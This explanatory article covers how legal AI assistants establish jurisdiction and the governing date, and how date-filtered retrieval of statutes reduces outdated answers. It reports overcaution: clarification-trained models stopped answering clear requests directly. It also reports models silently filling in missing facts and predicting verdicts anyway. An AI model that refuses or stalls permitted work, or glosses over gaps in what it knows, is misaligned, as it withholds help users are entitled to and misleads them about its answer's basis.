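Finally, the assistant could give short answers for several places. "In England, a private landlord now needs a listed ground to evict a tenant. In Wales, a landlord can still give notice, usually of six months, without a reason. In Scotland, a landlord needs a listed ground if the tenancy began after November 2017. If you tell me where the home is and when any notice arrived, I can be more specific." A tenant in Belfast would still have to reply, because this answer doesn't cover Northern Ireland. The method works much better for a country with three or four legal systems than for one with fifty states, and the assistant has to match each rule to the right place.

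Published guidelines for models leave open whether to ask for the user's location. In its *Model Spec* (2025), a description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told them to handle unclear requests with "a robust answer or a safe guess", stating assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". The version that replaced it in October 2026 has a subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people want, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). That gives inference more prominence, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the two versions similar in practice. Wang and Suresh recommend asking for a missing location or stating which place the answer covers.

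### A simple rule, with illustrative numbers

Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess of the place is right, L the harm that an answer for the wrong place would do, and c the cost of asking. The assistant should ask when

(1 − p) × L > c

The left side is the expected harm of guessing. The numbers that follow are only an illustration.

Suppose a user asks how long they have to file a defence to an eviction claim. The assistant is 70% sure where the user is, and a wrong guess would make them miss the deadline and lose £2,000. The expected harm of guessing is therefore 0.3 × £2,000 = £600. If replying to a question takes £1 worth of the user's time, the assistant should ask. It should ask even if it is 99% sure of the place, because the expected harm would still be £20.

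Now suppose the user asks what a fixed-term tenancy is. The definition varies little between places, so a wrong guess might waste £2 worth of time. The expected harm is 60p, which is less than the cost of the question, so the assistant should just answer.

The cost of asking also includes the losses of users who leave when asked. If 5% of people close the chat when the assistant asks about the deadline, and all of them miss it, that adds 0.05 × £2,000 = £100 and brings c to £101. Asking is still better than a guess with a 70% chance of being right, but no longer better than one with a 99% chance.

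The rule comes from decision theory. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask when their best action risks a large loss compared with what they could do with full information. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on assistants that remember users' preferences, allows for mistaken replies. In its model, an assistant should ask only if its expected error exceeds the cost of asking plus the error rate of the replies. If one user in ten names the wrong place, asking about the deadline costs another £200, or £301 in total. If three in ten do, the replies are no better than the assistant's own guess, so asking is pointless.

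To compare the other responses, suppose that inference raises the chance of a right guess to 90%, and that half the users in other places notice when an answer names the wrong place. Assume that short answers for several places take each user £1 worth of time to read, and that one in five users outside the place the assistant would have guessed still follows the wrong rule after reading them. If the assistant instead adds a question at the end of its answer, assume that half the users reply and get the right answer.

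| Response | Expected cost, filing deadline | Expected cost, general definition |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without naming the place | £600 | £0.60 |
| Infer the place from context | £200 | £0.20 |
| Answer for one place and say so | £300 | £0.30 |
| Ask first | £101 | £1.10 |
| Short answers for several places | £121 | £1.12 |
| Short answers, then a question | £61.50 | £1.56 |

For the deadline, giving short answers and then asking where the user is works best, because people who never reply still get something useful. Asking first would be better if fewer than about 3% of users left without replying. It would also be better in the United States if the assistant could not fit enough states' rules into a short answer. For the definition, every option has so little downside that the assistant can infer the place and name it.

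### Do models ask when they should?

A model can follow such a rule only if it detects that a fact is missing, and it often doesn't. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) cites a test in which models silently filled in omitted facts 41.1% of the time. It also cites evidence that training models to reason made them 24% worse, on average, at declining to answer.

The same problem occurs with legal questions. In *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), 16 students read real Chinese civil cases for two minutes and then described them from memory to a legal assistant. Law students included 87% of the key details, and the other students included 68%. When the researchers gave three models consultations with essential details missing, the models told the user that details were missing in only 4% to 7% of the consultations, and predicted the court's decision anyway in 34% to 41%.

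*Thomson* (2026), a report on training a language model, tests whether a model recognises when a legal question leaves out necessary facts, which can include the place. Each of the 144 questions omits one to six such facts. In one, a goat has injured two farmhands, and the question omits the goat's owner and the state whose law applies. The test does not measure whether the model's final answer improves once the user supplies the missing facts.

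Training can make models ask more questions. In *When and What to Ask*, Zhao, Fang and Cheng (2026) removed details from exam questions in medicine, mathematics and other subjects. A second model played the user and revealed a detail only when asked. In only about 12% of cases, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, obtained every missing detail before answering.

The researchers then trained a small model with rewards and penalties. It lost 2 points for answering too early and 0.8 for a question that addressed none of the missing information, and it gained 1 point for a question that covered all of it. After training, the model had all the missing information before giving 68% of its answers, up from 21%, and its accuracy rose from 33% to 62%. Prompting the untrained model to ask before answering raised accuracy to only 49%.

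Better questions cannot explain all of that gain, because the training also raised the model's score from 65% to 94% on complete medical questions, where it had nothing to ask. But the training also made the model less likely to answer clear requests directly. In a separate set of tasks, the original model did so every time, while the trained one did so only 62.5% of the time. A legal assistant trained this way might needlessly ask for a user's city before explaining what a lease is.

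### Do the answers improve?

No controlled study appears to have measured whether asking where the user is makes legal answers more accurate. The closest evidence is the main LexPilot experiment, in which the missing details were facts of the case and Chinese law always applied.

Zhang and colleagues had ten models predict whether the court would support each claim in 432 court judgments. The models predicted once from an incomplete account, once after asking another model, which played the user, up to three rounds of questions, and once from a complete account. On the scale in the table, 0 is chance agreement with the court and 1 is perfect agreement.

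| Model | Incomplete account | After asking | Complete account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.592 |

Asking helped eight of the ten models, but these three recovered only between a quarter and two fifths of the score they had lost because of the missing facts. The content of the questions mattered a great deal. When the researchers supplied dialogues whose questions missed the disputed facts, Claude's score fell to 0.386, below its score without any questions.

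A missing location should be easier to handle than a missing fact about a disputed loan, because the assistant knows what to ask and most users can answer in a word. Asking may therefore help more than these results suggest. But the simulated user in the main experiment always cooperated, so the scores do not account for people who would have given up.

Evidence from legal referral supports the same conclusion. FETCH, a tool that matches people with lawyers in Oregon, asks follow-up questions to work out what kind of problem they have. For *On Wednesdays, We Ask Questions*, Steenhuis and Harvey (2026) wrote 200 scenarios, each with a hidden fact that could change the category. In one, a user has a painful knee, and the hidden fact is that they injured it while stocking shelves at work. The tool's questions drew out the hidden fact in 138 scenarios. With the users' replies, the tool then corrected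 18 wrong classifications but changed four correct ones to wrong ones.

People may not volunteer that they have experienced domestic violence, and the tool asked a question that would reveal it in only two of 20 scenarios. Steenhuis and Harvey are considering fixed screening questions for such cases. Similarly, a developer could require the assistant to establish the relevant place for every question about tenancy, tax, benefits, employment or voting, so that the check does not depend on the model detecting that the place is missing.

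*Intelligent Legal Assistant* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a legal assistant that has users select their location before it asks about missing facts. In a blind comparison, 100 users rated its accuracy at 4.8 out of 5, against 3.2 for GPT-4o. These ratings measure users' impressions rather than legal correctness. The system also searched a legal database, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of asking for location.

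An assistant's questions can also make people less careful with its answer. In *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), 180 people used an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a flat or a door lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Some of the assistant's recommendations broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a two-week installation when the user needed the lock within a week.

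People who had answered questions were more satisfied and spent 55 seconds reviewing each recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others, and also accepted more of the correct ones. They accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the error concerned a topic that a question had covered, and 43% when it did not.

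If the same happens with legal questions, a tenant who has just said their flat is in New South Wales may be especially likely to trust a wrong deadline for that state. So an assistant that asks for the location still needs to look up the local rule and link to it.

### What legal aid websites ask

Legal aid organisations have long needed to know where people live, partly because each serves a particular area. Illinois Legal Aid Online starts by asking for the legal problem, the zip code and whether the user wants a lawyer, forms or information, according to ILAO's *Triage*. It uses the location to find organisations that cover the area. Only people who want a lawyer have to give their household size and then answer a question about income.

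According to Stanford Law School, users of Missouri Tenant Help first answer fixed questions about citizenship, income and location. They then describe their problem, and a language model compares the description with the legal aid group's eligibility rules. If the model needs more information, it writes follow-up questions.

These sites need to ask less about jurisdiction than a general chatbot, whose users could be anywhere. On a service for Missouri tenants, for example, the state whose law matters most is already known. In FETCH's scoring, Steenhuis and Harvey count a question about venue as irrelevant because it would not help categorize an Oregon resident's problem.

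### Which place, and which date?

Asking where a user lives often won't tell an assistant which place's rules apply. A student staying with parents in Glasgow may need English law for a flat in Leeds. A nurse who lives in New Jersey and works in New York needs to know New York's minimum wage, but may have to deal with both states' income taxes. A contract may name the law that governs it, but in many countries consumers and employees keep some local protections whatever it says.

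Users may not know which of these places counts. *Asking What Matters* (2026) notes that, in software tasks, a question has little value if the user can't answer it. Few people could say which law governs their contract, but most could check whether it has a clause headed "governing law". An assistant should therefore ask for a fact the user can check and work out the jurisdiction itself.

When an assistant asks where the user is, it can also ask for the date that determines which rules apply, such as the date of an English eviction notice. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026), which trains models to ask clarifying questions, gives the example of a question about a company's tax losses when the accounts cover both 2018 and 2019. Models often pick a year without asking. The method rewards a model according to how much the user's reply raises the likelihood of the correct answer,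 so asking which year the user means is rewarded more than a vague request for details.

| Topic | Place to ask for | Date to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Eviction | Where the home is | When the landlord served the notice, and sometimes when the tenancy began |
| Minimum wage | Where the employee works, including the city | When the employee worked the hours |
| US tax deadline after a disaster | Where the taxpayer lives | When the president declared the disaster |
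| Voting | Where the voter is registered or wants to register | The date of the election |
| Contract dispute | Where the parties are, and any law the contract names | When they signed, and when the dispute arose |

Naming a country such as the UK is not always precise enough, and it is even harder to tell whether a city's rules apply. A home with a Los Angeles postal address may be outside the city limits, where a different rent rule applies. If the user isn't sure whether they live in the city, the assistant can explain both rules and point to the city's address search.

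### Privacy and repeated questions

Inferring the place from a device or a stored profile saves the user a question, but it uses personal data that the user may not have meant to share for this purpose. Steenhuis and Harvey cite the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as requiring intake questions to be "adequate, relevant, and limited". For most tenancy questions, the assistant needs only the country or state, not a street address or a phone's exact position. Similarly, the Illinois site asks about household size and income only when someone wants a lawyer.

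Asking openly can also put users off. Steenhuis and Harvey cite usability studies of court websites in which people hesitated or stopped because they did not understand a question or did not know how the site would use their answer. Giving a short reason may help, as in "Which state is the flat in? The deadline differs between states." Oregon State Bar staff who tried an early version of FETCH complained that it repeated questions and asked for information the user had already given. Steenhuis and Harvey warn that this could make people give up before they get a referral, though they did not measure how many do.

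An assistant that remembers the user's location can avoid asking for it again, but it also needs to remember what the place refers to. Suppose a nurse lives in New Jersey and works in New York. If the assistant stores only "New Jersey" after the nurse asks about a flat there, it may later apply New Jersey's minimum wage to the New York job. It could instead store "home: New Jersey" and ask where the job is when the nurse asks about wages.

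## Does looking up the law prevent outdated answers?

An assistant that knows the place and the date still needs the text of the rule. Looking up the law prevents many outdated answers, but how many depends on what the assistant searches. In a test on German statutes, every model reached more correct outcomes when it searched only the versions in force on the relevant date than when it searched the web. The models still made errors, and the method works only if someone maintains an archive of old versions.

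### How a search by date works

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) gives the example of a German tenant whose landlord ended the lease on 10 February 2025. The tenant objected by email ten days later, and the landlord replied that an objection needs a signed letter. Until the end of 2024 the landlord would have been right. Since 1 January 2025, section 574b of the German Civil Code has accepted any readable message that names its sender, so the email was enough. A model that learned only the earlier rule would give the outdated answer that the landlord is right.

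Date-filtered retrieval is meant to prevent this. The system takes the governing date from the question, here 20 February 2025, and discards every version that was not in force on that date, including the one that required a signature. It then ranks the remaining sections by how well they match the question and gives the model the full text of the best matches.

The filter has to come before the ranking because successive versions of a section often differ by only a word or a number, so a search that compares wording can barely tell them apart. *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026) gives the example of the main rate of French corporation tax, which has stayed in article 219 of the tax code while changing from 33⅓% in 2018 to 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022.

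The archive should select the version of a statute that applies, because models are often wrong about statute dates. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on which version of a Chinese statute was in force on a given day. The best were right about 60% of the time.

Prior and colleagues built two systems of this kind. In both, a simple text pattern finds the date in the question, and the model names the statute that applies. One system then converts the question and the statute's passages into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, finds the six passages closest to the question, and gives the model the complete sections they come from. In the other, the model reads the statute's table of contents and chooses the sections. Supplying complete sections reduces the risk that the model sees a rule without its conditions.

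### 312 questions about German law

The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro write 697 questions from old and new versions of six German statutes, including the civil code, the income tax act and the code of criminal procedure. Two law students and a lawyer checked them and kept 312. They rejected a question if, for example, both versions of the rule led to the same result.

Of the 312 questions, 115 (including the tenant's email) depended on changes made after 1 November 2024, which ChatGPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 had not seen in training. The other 197 were about earlier events for which the current rule gives the wrong answer. The researchers tested ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek v3.2 on these 197.

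One question about earlier events concerns a driver whom police stopped on 3 March 2017 on suspicion of drunk driving. An officer ordered a blood sample without asking a judge, although one was on duty. The order was unlawful because police then needed a judge's approval unless the delay would endanger the evidence. From 24 August 2017, a new rule allowed police to order the test themselves in such cases. A model with recency bias applies the new rule and wrongly answers that the order was lawful.

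In 84 of the 197 questions, the model had to combine several sections. In one of these, an auditor's careless report of March 2020 cost a company €1.2 million. The company could recover only €1 million, the limit on the auditor's liability at the time. Under today's limit of €1.5 million, it would recover the full loss.

Each model answered from memory, with web search and with both date-filtered systems. The table shows how often the legal conclusion was fully correct.

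| Model | Questions | Memory | Web search | Date filter, by similarity | Date filter, by contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Changes after the cutoff | 40% | 47% | 83% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Changes after the cutoff | 24% | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Earlier events, one section | 50% | 47% | 73% | 73% |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | Earlier events, several sections | 43% | 39% | 57% | 62% |
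| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier events, one section | 35% | 64% | 79% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Earlier events, several sections | 26% | 64% | 74% | 79% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Earlier events, one section | 37% | 40% | 50% | 44% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | Earlier events, several sections | 27% | 30% | 39% | 45% |

Both filtered systems beat memory and web search in every row. The two performed similarly, which suggests that limiting the search to the right period matters more than how the system picks sections from that period.

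Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so a model that guessed would often get the conclusion right. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion from memory in 40% of cases, but its reasoning was not fully correct in any of them. With the date filter, its reasoning was fully correct for 46% to 50% of the questions, while its conclusions were correct for 83%. A flawed explanation may not bother a tenant who only wants to know whether the email counts, but it is a problem for one who has to argue the point with the landlord.

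The prompt probably lowered some of the memory scores, because it required the models to answer only from the legal texts provided and to decline if these were insufficient, but the memory setting provided no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 of its 115 questions, and Claude Opus 4.5 declined 25 of the 113 questions about a single section. Declining counted as a failure, though it would do a user less harm than a confident wrong answer. ChatGPT-5.1 never declined, so readers had no warning when it was wrong.

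A smaller Gemini model marked the answers. Cymbler and colleagues object to this method because a model that prefers current law may accept an answer that makes the same mistake. Here, though, the model had a reference answer to compare with, and a legal expert independently marked 192 of the answers. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), agreement between the model and the expert was 0.86 for conclusions but only 0.55 for whether the answer cited the right provisions. Marking errors of this size are much too small to explain the gap between the filtered systems and answering from memory.

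### Why web search is less reliable

Web search greatly helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 with recent changes, but on earlier events ChatGPT-5.2 did slightly worse with search than from memory. Models that searched could still apply the wrong version of the law. For changes after its cutoff, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version in only 17% of its web-search answers, compared with 73% to 75% with a date filter.

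Prior and colleagues also split the questions about earlier law by whether the events came before or after October 2014. With web search, the models' average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.20 to 0.24 lower for the earlier events. The other settings showed no statistically significant gap. Search engines may favour newer pages, or the web may have fewer pages about law from 2008 than from 2020. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and the researchers call their evidence for recency bias mixed.

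Language models can add their own preference for newer pages when they rank search results. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) had seven models rank 100 passages by relevance. The researchers then added invented publication dates, from 1926 for the top passage to 2025 for the bottom one, and had the models rank the passages again. The top ten became 0.8 to 4.8 years newer on average, depending on the model and the set of questions, and one passage moved 95 places.

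That is a modest effect, since reversing the order completely would have made the top ten 90 years newer. The top ten also started with the oldest dates, so any reshuffling would have made it newer, and part of the shift may be noise. In another test, the researchers took pairs of equally relevant passages and put an old date on the one a model had chosen and a recent date on the other. This reversed the choice in up to a quarter of pairs on average. The passages were not legal texts and the models are now old, but in a search about the 2017 blood sample, a ranking model may still place the page with the later date higher, and that page is more likely to describe the new rule. A date filter prevents this by removing the new rule before the ranking starts.

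A search can also return an outdated page, which can make an answer worse than no search would. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) collected 317 pieces of official guidance, law and technical documentation that later changed. They gave models a single outdated document on each question the models had answered correctly without one. This overturned 30% of a Llama model's correct answers and 37% of a Qwen model's, even though the prompt did not tell the models to trust the document. Outdated documents also overturned 74 of 83 correct medical answers from GPT-5.5, a much stronger model.

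The same researchers showed models an old document and asked about a date when it still applied, and then about a date when it no longer did. Changing only the date in the question had little effect on the answers. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance stopped applying, the larger Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases and the larger Llama model in at least 47. A retrieval system should therefore include the dates when each section it supplies is in force. A label such as "In force from 1 January 2025" is much more useful to the model than the page's publication date.

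### How much does the date filter itself add?

The German systems differed from web search in two ways: they used a filter and a clean collection of statutes. To test the filter's effect separately, Prior and colleagues removed it for some of the questions and kept the rest of the system. They report a substantial drop in accuracy but give no figure.

Cymbler and colleagues tested eleven models on 209 questions about past French tax rules. They assembled 32,436 dated versions of articles, starting in 1938 and running to 2031 because some French rules already have a future start date. The models gave both the right article and the right number for 3.0% of the questions from memory, 2.7% with a search of current law, and 98.3% with a search of all versions by date.

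The low scores largely result from how the researchers chose the questions. They dropped every question that any of the models could answer from memory, and the current text contained the right number for only one of the rest. The 98.3% is more informative because it shows that a dated archive can almost always supply a particular figure if the question states the date. Most of the questions also gave the article number, which a lawyer might know but a tenant usually would not.

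The gain is smaller in a test based on real court cases. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) tested models on 1,670 disputes from three Thai courts and had them search either today's statutes or those in force when the court decided. Answers were marked out of ten using the Thai bar examiners' scheme. Across 13 open-weight models, which anyone can download, searching the older statutes instead of today's raised the average mark by 0.11 if the law had since been amended and by 0.47 if it had been repealed. Muse Glimmer 30B, which searched often, gained 0.32 and 1.51 respectively.

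Several of the weaker models rarely or never searched, which partly explains the small averages. The search tool also often missed the sections the court had relied on, and a filter cannot help when that happens. The tool found those sections 48% of the time in the older statutes and 40% of the time in today's.

Many amendments also don't change the answer to the question. Akarajaradwong and colleagues gave the models the correct sections in either the old or the current wording and compared the scores. The models scored 0.45 points lower with the current wording if the amendment had changed the rule at issue, and no lower if it had changed only the phrasing. In one Thai case about dividing property on divorce, the old text refers to "the man and the woman" and the new text refers to each spouse, but both require an equal division.

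The German and French tests consist almost entirely of questions whose answer depends on the version of the law, so the gains on them overstate how much the filter would help in an average conversation. But a user can't tell in advance whether an amendment matters to their question, and laws often change. About half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite a law that has since been amended or repealed.

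Newer models also answer legal questions better without searching. On a separate set of 500 of the Thai cases, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 7.40 from memory and 7.78 when it searched the law in force at the time. GPT-6.1 Sol rose from 6.90 to 7.28. The open-weight DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which scored much lower from memory, gained 2.60 points and reached 6.39. A good archive therefore helps a developer more if they use a cheaper model.

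### Training a model to search by date

A filter doesn't help if the model leaves the date out of its search. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, LegalSearch-R1, to search both the web and a database of Chinese law. The database contains every historical version of 16 major statutes, with the dates when each article took effect and ceased to apply.

When the model sends a query to the store, a second language model extracts any dates, article numbers and legal terms. The store drops versions that were not in force at the time and ranks the remaining articles in three lists: by exact keywords, by similarity of meaning, and by a standard formula that gives rare shared words more weight. It then combines the lists:

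score = 3 ÷ (60 + keyword rank) + 2 ÷ (60 + meaning rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + shared-word rank)

The constant 60 keeps a single first place from deciding the result, and the numerators give exact keywords the most influence. The formula has no term for the date. Suppose a repealed version of an article comes first in all three lists and the version in force comes second. The repealed version would score 6/61, or 0.098, and the valid one 6/62, or 0.097, so the repealed version would rank first if the filter had not removed it.

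The filter is only as precise as the date in the query. For "2017", the system keeps every version that was in force at any point that year. A German database built this way would return both the old and new blood-sample rules, because the rule changed in August. The model would have to search for 3 March 2017 to get only the old one.

During training, the model tried each question eight times. An attempt earned a point if it followed the required format and gave the correct answer, and the training made the choices in successful attempts more likely. Searching by date earned no points in itself, but the method gave extra weight to choices the model was uncertain about, which often included whether to put a date in a search. Over 112 training steps, the number of dated searches rose from about 100 to more than 250. On the main test, the trained model made 502 dated searches, while other search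 systems built on the same base model made between 97 and 227.

The results show that a model can be good at finding the text of a law and still be poor at using it. When asked to recite an article as it stood on a given date, LegalSearch-R1 scored 96.7 out of 100 for matching the wording, while the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, working from memory, scored 63.3. But on real people's requests for legal advice, LegalSearch-R1 scored only 35.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 43.0. LegalSearch-R1's score on those requests was low even though training had more than doubled it from 14.8.

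One test case concerns a couple who both died in 2004 and left three conflicting wills: a handwritten one from 2001, a notarised one from 2002 and an audio recording from 2004. Under the law at the time, a recording could not override a notarised will. Since 2021, the latest will prevails whatever its form. The model found the change through a web search, searched the store for "2004 notarized will" and correctly chose the notarised one.

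Fan and colleagues credit the filter with returning the old inheritance law instead of the 2021 code, but their log shows an article of the code among the results, marked with its effective date. The filter seems to have let the article through, and the model chose correctly between the two laws. This is another reason to print each law's effective date beside its text.

### Databases that record each change

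Prior and colleagues took old versions of the law from buzer.de, a private website, because Germany publishes no official archive that software can read. A store like this holds separate, dated texts. A more structured database also records which chapter each section belongs to and which Act created, changed or repealed it.

*Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) specifies a fixed set of operations that a language model can call on such a database. To answer the blood-sample question, a model would look up the identifier of section 81a of the code of criminal procedure and retrieve the version valid on 3 March 2017. It could then retrieve the surrounding chapter, or the Act that later changed the section. The same identifier and date always return the same text unless the database has changed. The model cannot write its own database query, so it cannot write one that omits the date.

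The system logs every step, so a lawyer can see which version of the law the answer relied on. The model can still misread the question and request the wrong section or date, but the mistake is then visible in the log. De Martim's paper describes a design and does not test whether people get better answers.

A database of the text of laws also misses court decisions that suspend or invalidate a provision without changing its wording. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes recording such decisions as an unsolved problem, so the assistant also needs a citator or a search of recent decisions.

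### When the archive has gaps

Someone has to enter each amendment with the right dates and, where no official old versions of the law exist, reconstruct them from the amending Acts. A mistake in one amendment can corrupt every later version, and language models are not yet a safe way to do the reconstruction. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

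Shah and colleagues tested the effect of a missing entry using internet technical standards, which replace one another much as regulations do. Four models checked answers that cited a replaced standard. The models could see the titles, dates and summaries of both the old standard and the new one. In 24 cases, the researchers deleted the replacement from an official-looking record, which then listed the old standard as in force.

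Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of the 24 errors when it had only the documents, but just one when it also had the faulty record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to nine and Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to nine. The models relied on the record over the documents. When warned that the record was incomplete, these three models caught most of the errors it had made them miss, but they also began to wrongly flag valid standards again.

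An assistant could make the same mistake with law. If its archive lacks the amendment about tenants' emails, the old section 574b will have no end date and will pass the filter for February 2025. The assistant would then give an outdated answer with an official citation. The archive therefore needs a date showing how current it is, and the assistant should search separately for anything newer. An assistant for the whole United States would have to do this for fifty states and their cities.

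### Which date should the filter use?

The German questions state their dates in full, so a text pattern can find them. Real users may write "last spring", give no date, or mention several. The tenant's question gives the dates of the landlord's notice and the email, but both fall in February 2025, so either leads to the right version of the law. If the notice had arrived in December 2024 and the tenant had replied in January, the system would have needed to know that the date of the reply decides whether an email is enough.

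Models often get this wrong. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on real Chinese civil disputes that courts decided after a new Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. Given the facts of each case, the models had to name the provisions that applied, without searching. All nine scored above 70% when the new Code governed and below 25% when an older statute did. Most of their errors came from applying the Code to older events. These results are much stronger evidence of recency bias than those of the German test.

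Lack of knowledge does not explain the errors. When Huang and colleagues showed the models a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or the earlier statute, the models were right at least 88% of the time. A short reminder to consider when the events happened and whether the new law applies retroactively to them raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on the older cases from about 14% to about 50%. Claude Opus 4.6's score rose only from about 2% to between 10% and 13%. A developer can easily add such a reminder to the system prompt, but it does not replace working out the date.

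Even the right date does not always settle which rule applies. Chinese courts can apply the new Code to earlier events in some situations, such as when the old law had a gap. In those cases, a filter set to the date of the events would exclude the provision the court used. The Thai test filters by the date of the judgment, which can also exclude the right law, because a court may apply the law from the time of the events. Some of the laws in the test had already been repealed when the court relied on them.

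Transitional rules cause a similar problem in England. The tenant in Leeds with a section 21 notice of 5 April 2026 needs both the law of that day, to know whether the notice was valid, and the later rule that gave the landlord until 31 July to go to court. A filter set to 5 April would drop the later rule if the archive dates it from 1 May. A safer system would search for the law on the date of the events, then search separately for transitional rules in every later Act that changed that law.

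### Errors that remain with the right text

The German test covers one country whose law rests mainly on statutes, and its models all date from 2025. Its questions are also artificial, with far fewer irrelevant or mistaken details than a real client's story would contain. The blood-sample question does contain a mistake, calling 3 March 2017 a Tuesday when it was a Friday, but this does not affect the answer. Of the 312 questions, 39 repeat an amendment that another question already covers.

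The test also cannot show why the filtered systems still failed. Depending on the system, Claude Opus 4.5 reached the wrong conclusion on about a fifth of the questions about earlier events or slightly more. Prior and colleagues suggest that models have trouble combining several old provisions, but the search may also have missed a section. Even with the filter, ChatGPT-5.2 declined to answer 11 to 20 questions in each group, perhaps because it had not received the text it needed.

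The Thai test separates the two causes because, in one setting, the researchers gave the models exactly the sections the court had relied on, as worded at the time. The five best models scored between 7.58 and 8.04 out of ten, within 0.4 points of their scores when they searched for the law themselves. Better search would add little for these models, since their remaining errors were mostly in applying the law to the facts.

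When given the right sections, the 13 commercial models reached the court's verdict in 72% to 92% of their answers. Some of the disputes may have been close enough for a competent lawyer to disagree with the court. But a user who sees the correct section quoted under an answer, with the correct dates, can't assume that the conclusion follows from it.

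## Can assistants look up the law of fifty states correctly?

A statutory survey lists every state's statutory answer to the same legal question. An assistant that serves the whole United States must answer for any state, so surveys test whether it can find the law outside the few places it handles best. In the largest test so far, the survey tools of the two main legal publishers answered 58% and 64% of questions correctly. A research system that prepares the text of each code more carefully answered 83% correctly.

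An assistant has much more law to search here than in the German test, which covered six statutes. Hariri and Ho (2025), in *AI for Statutory Simplification*, collected the statutes of all fifty states, which contain 1.8 million sections. States also publish their codes in different formats and use different names for the same thing. For example, Kansas has an "Employment Security Act", while Florida files its unemployment rules under "Reemployment Assistance".

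### 1,647 questions about unemployment insurance

Unemployment insurance pays people who lose their jobs through no fault of their own. Federal law sets a framework, and each state decides many of the details, such as how much to pay and when someone must return an overpayment. The US Department of Labor publishes a 200-page comparison of these rules, and about half a dozen lawyers spend roughly six months updating it.

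Hariri and Ho turned the 2023 edition into a set of questions called LaborBench. In one, the model has to say whether Alaska defines "employer" differently from the federal statute. In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) put 1,647 of the yes-or-no questions to Westlaw's AI Jurisdictional Surveys, the survey tool in Lexis+ AI, and STARA, a system built at Stanford. They compared the answers with the Department's tables.

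| System | Correct answers | "Yes" answers that were right | True "yes" cases found |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" to every question | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ordinary retrieval with 2024 models | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the official answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw AI wrongly answered "yes" 596 times, while Lexis+ AI did so only 97 times but missed most of the rules that existed. A worker who asks whether the state can cancel an overpayment may spend an afternoon on a hopeless application after a wrong "yes", or repay money they could have kept after a wrong "no".

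Westlaw AI's score may be even weaker than it looks. The first row of the table implies that half the official answers were "yes", but the error counts imply about 40%. If the lower figure is right, a program that always answered "no" would have scored about 60%.

The retrieval row comes from Hariri and Ho's earlier test of small models such as GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Afane and colleagues call it that test's best result, but it matches the average of the set-ups with retrieval. The best single set-up reached 72%, which reduces STARA's lead to 11 points and puts the commercial tools further behind. Without retrieval, the models averaged 54%.

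The test may account for part of Westlaw AI's low score. The tool accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to cut the explanations that the other tools received. For a question about farm workers, STARA and Lexis+ AI got more than 1,500 characters on the federal rule and on what counts as a farm. The paper also prints a pair of prompts for a question about drug and alcohol rules, but the Westlaw version is instead about whether a state considers earlier employers when it judges gross misconduct. That may be a mistake in the table. If the researchers entered the prompt as printed, Westlaw AI's answers don't show how accurately it reports the drug and alcohol rules.

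The official answers may also cause scoring errors because they describe the law in 2023, while commercial services search current codes. If a state has changed a rule since then, a tool that finds the new rule would lose a point.

### How STARA reads a code

Hariri and Ho's ordinary retrieval system gave the model the sections of law behind the five best matches for each question. In the 30 answers they checked by hand, the system supplied the right section 93% of the time, but the model cited it only 73% of the time. Even when the citation was right, the answer was wrong about a fifth of the time.

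STARA has a model decide whether each provision in a code meets the user's criteria, instead of picking a handful of passages. According to *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025), a program prepares the code by first dividing it into its smallest numbered parts, which in one section of federal immigration law are nested eight levels deep. It then joins or splits these parts into pieces of about 1,000 words. The researchers had found that pieces under 100 words often lacked context and that pieces over 2,000 words were too complex for the model.

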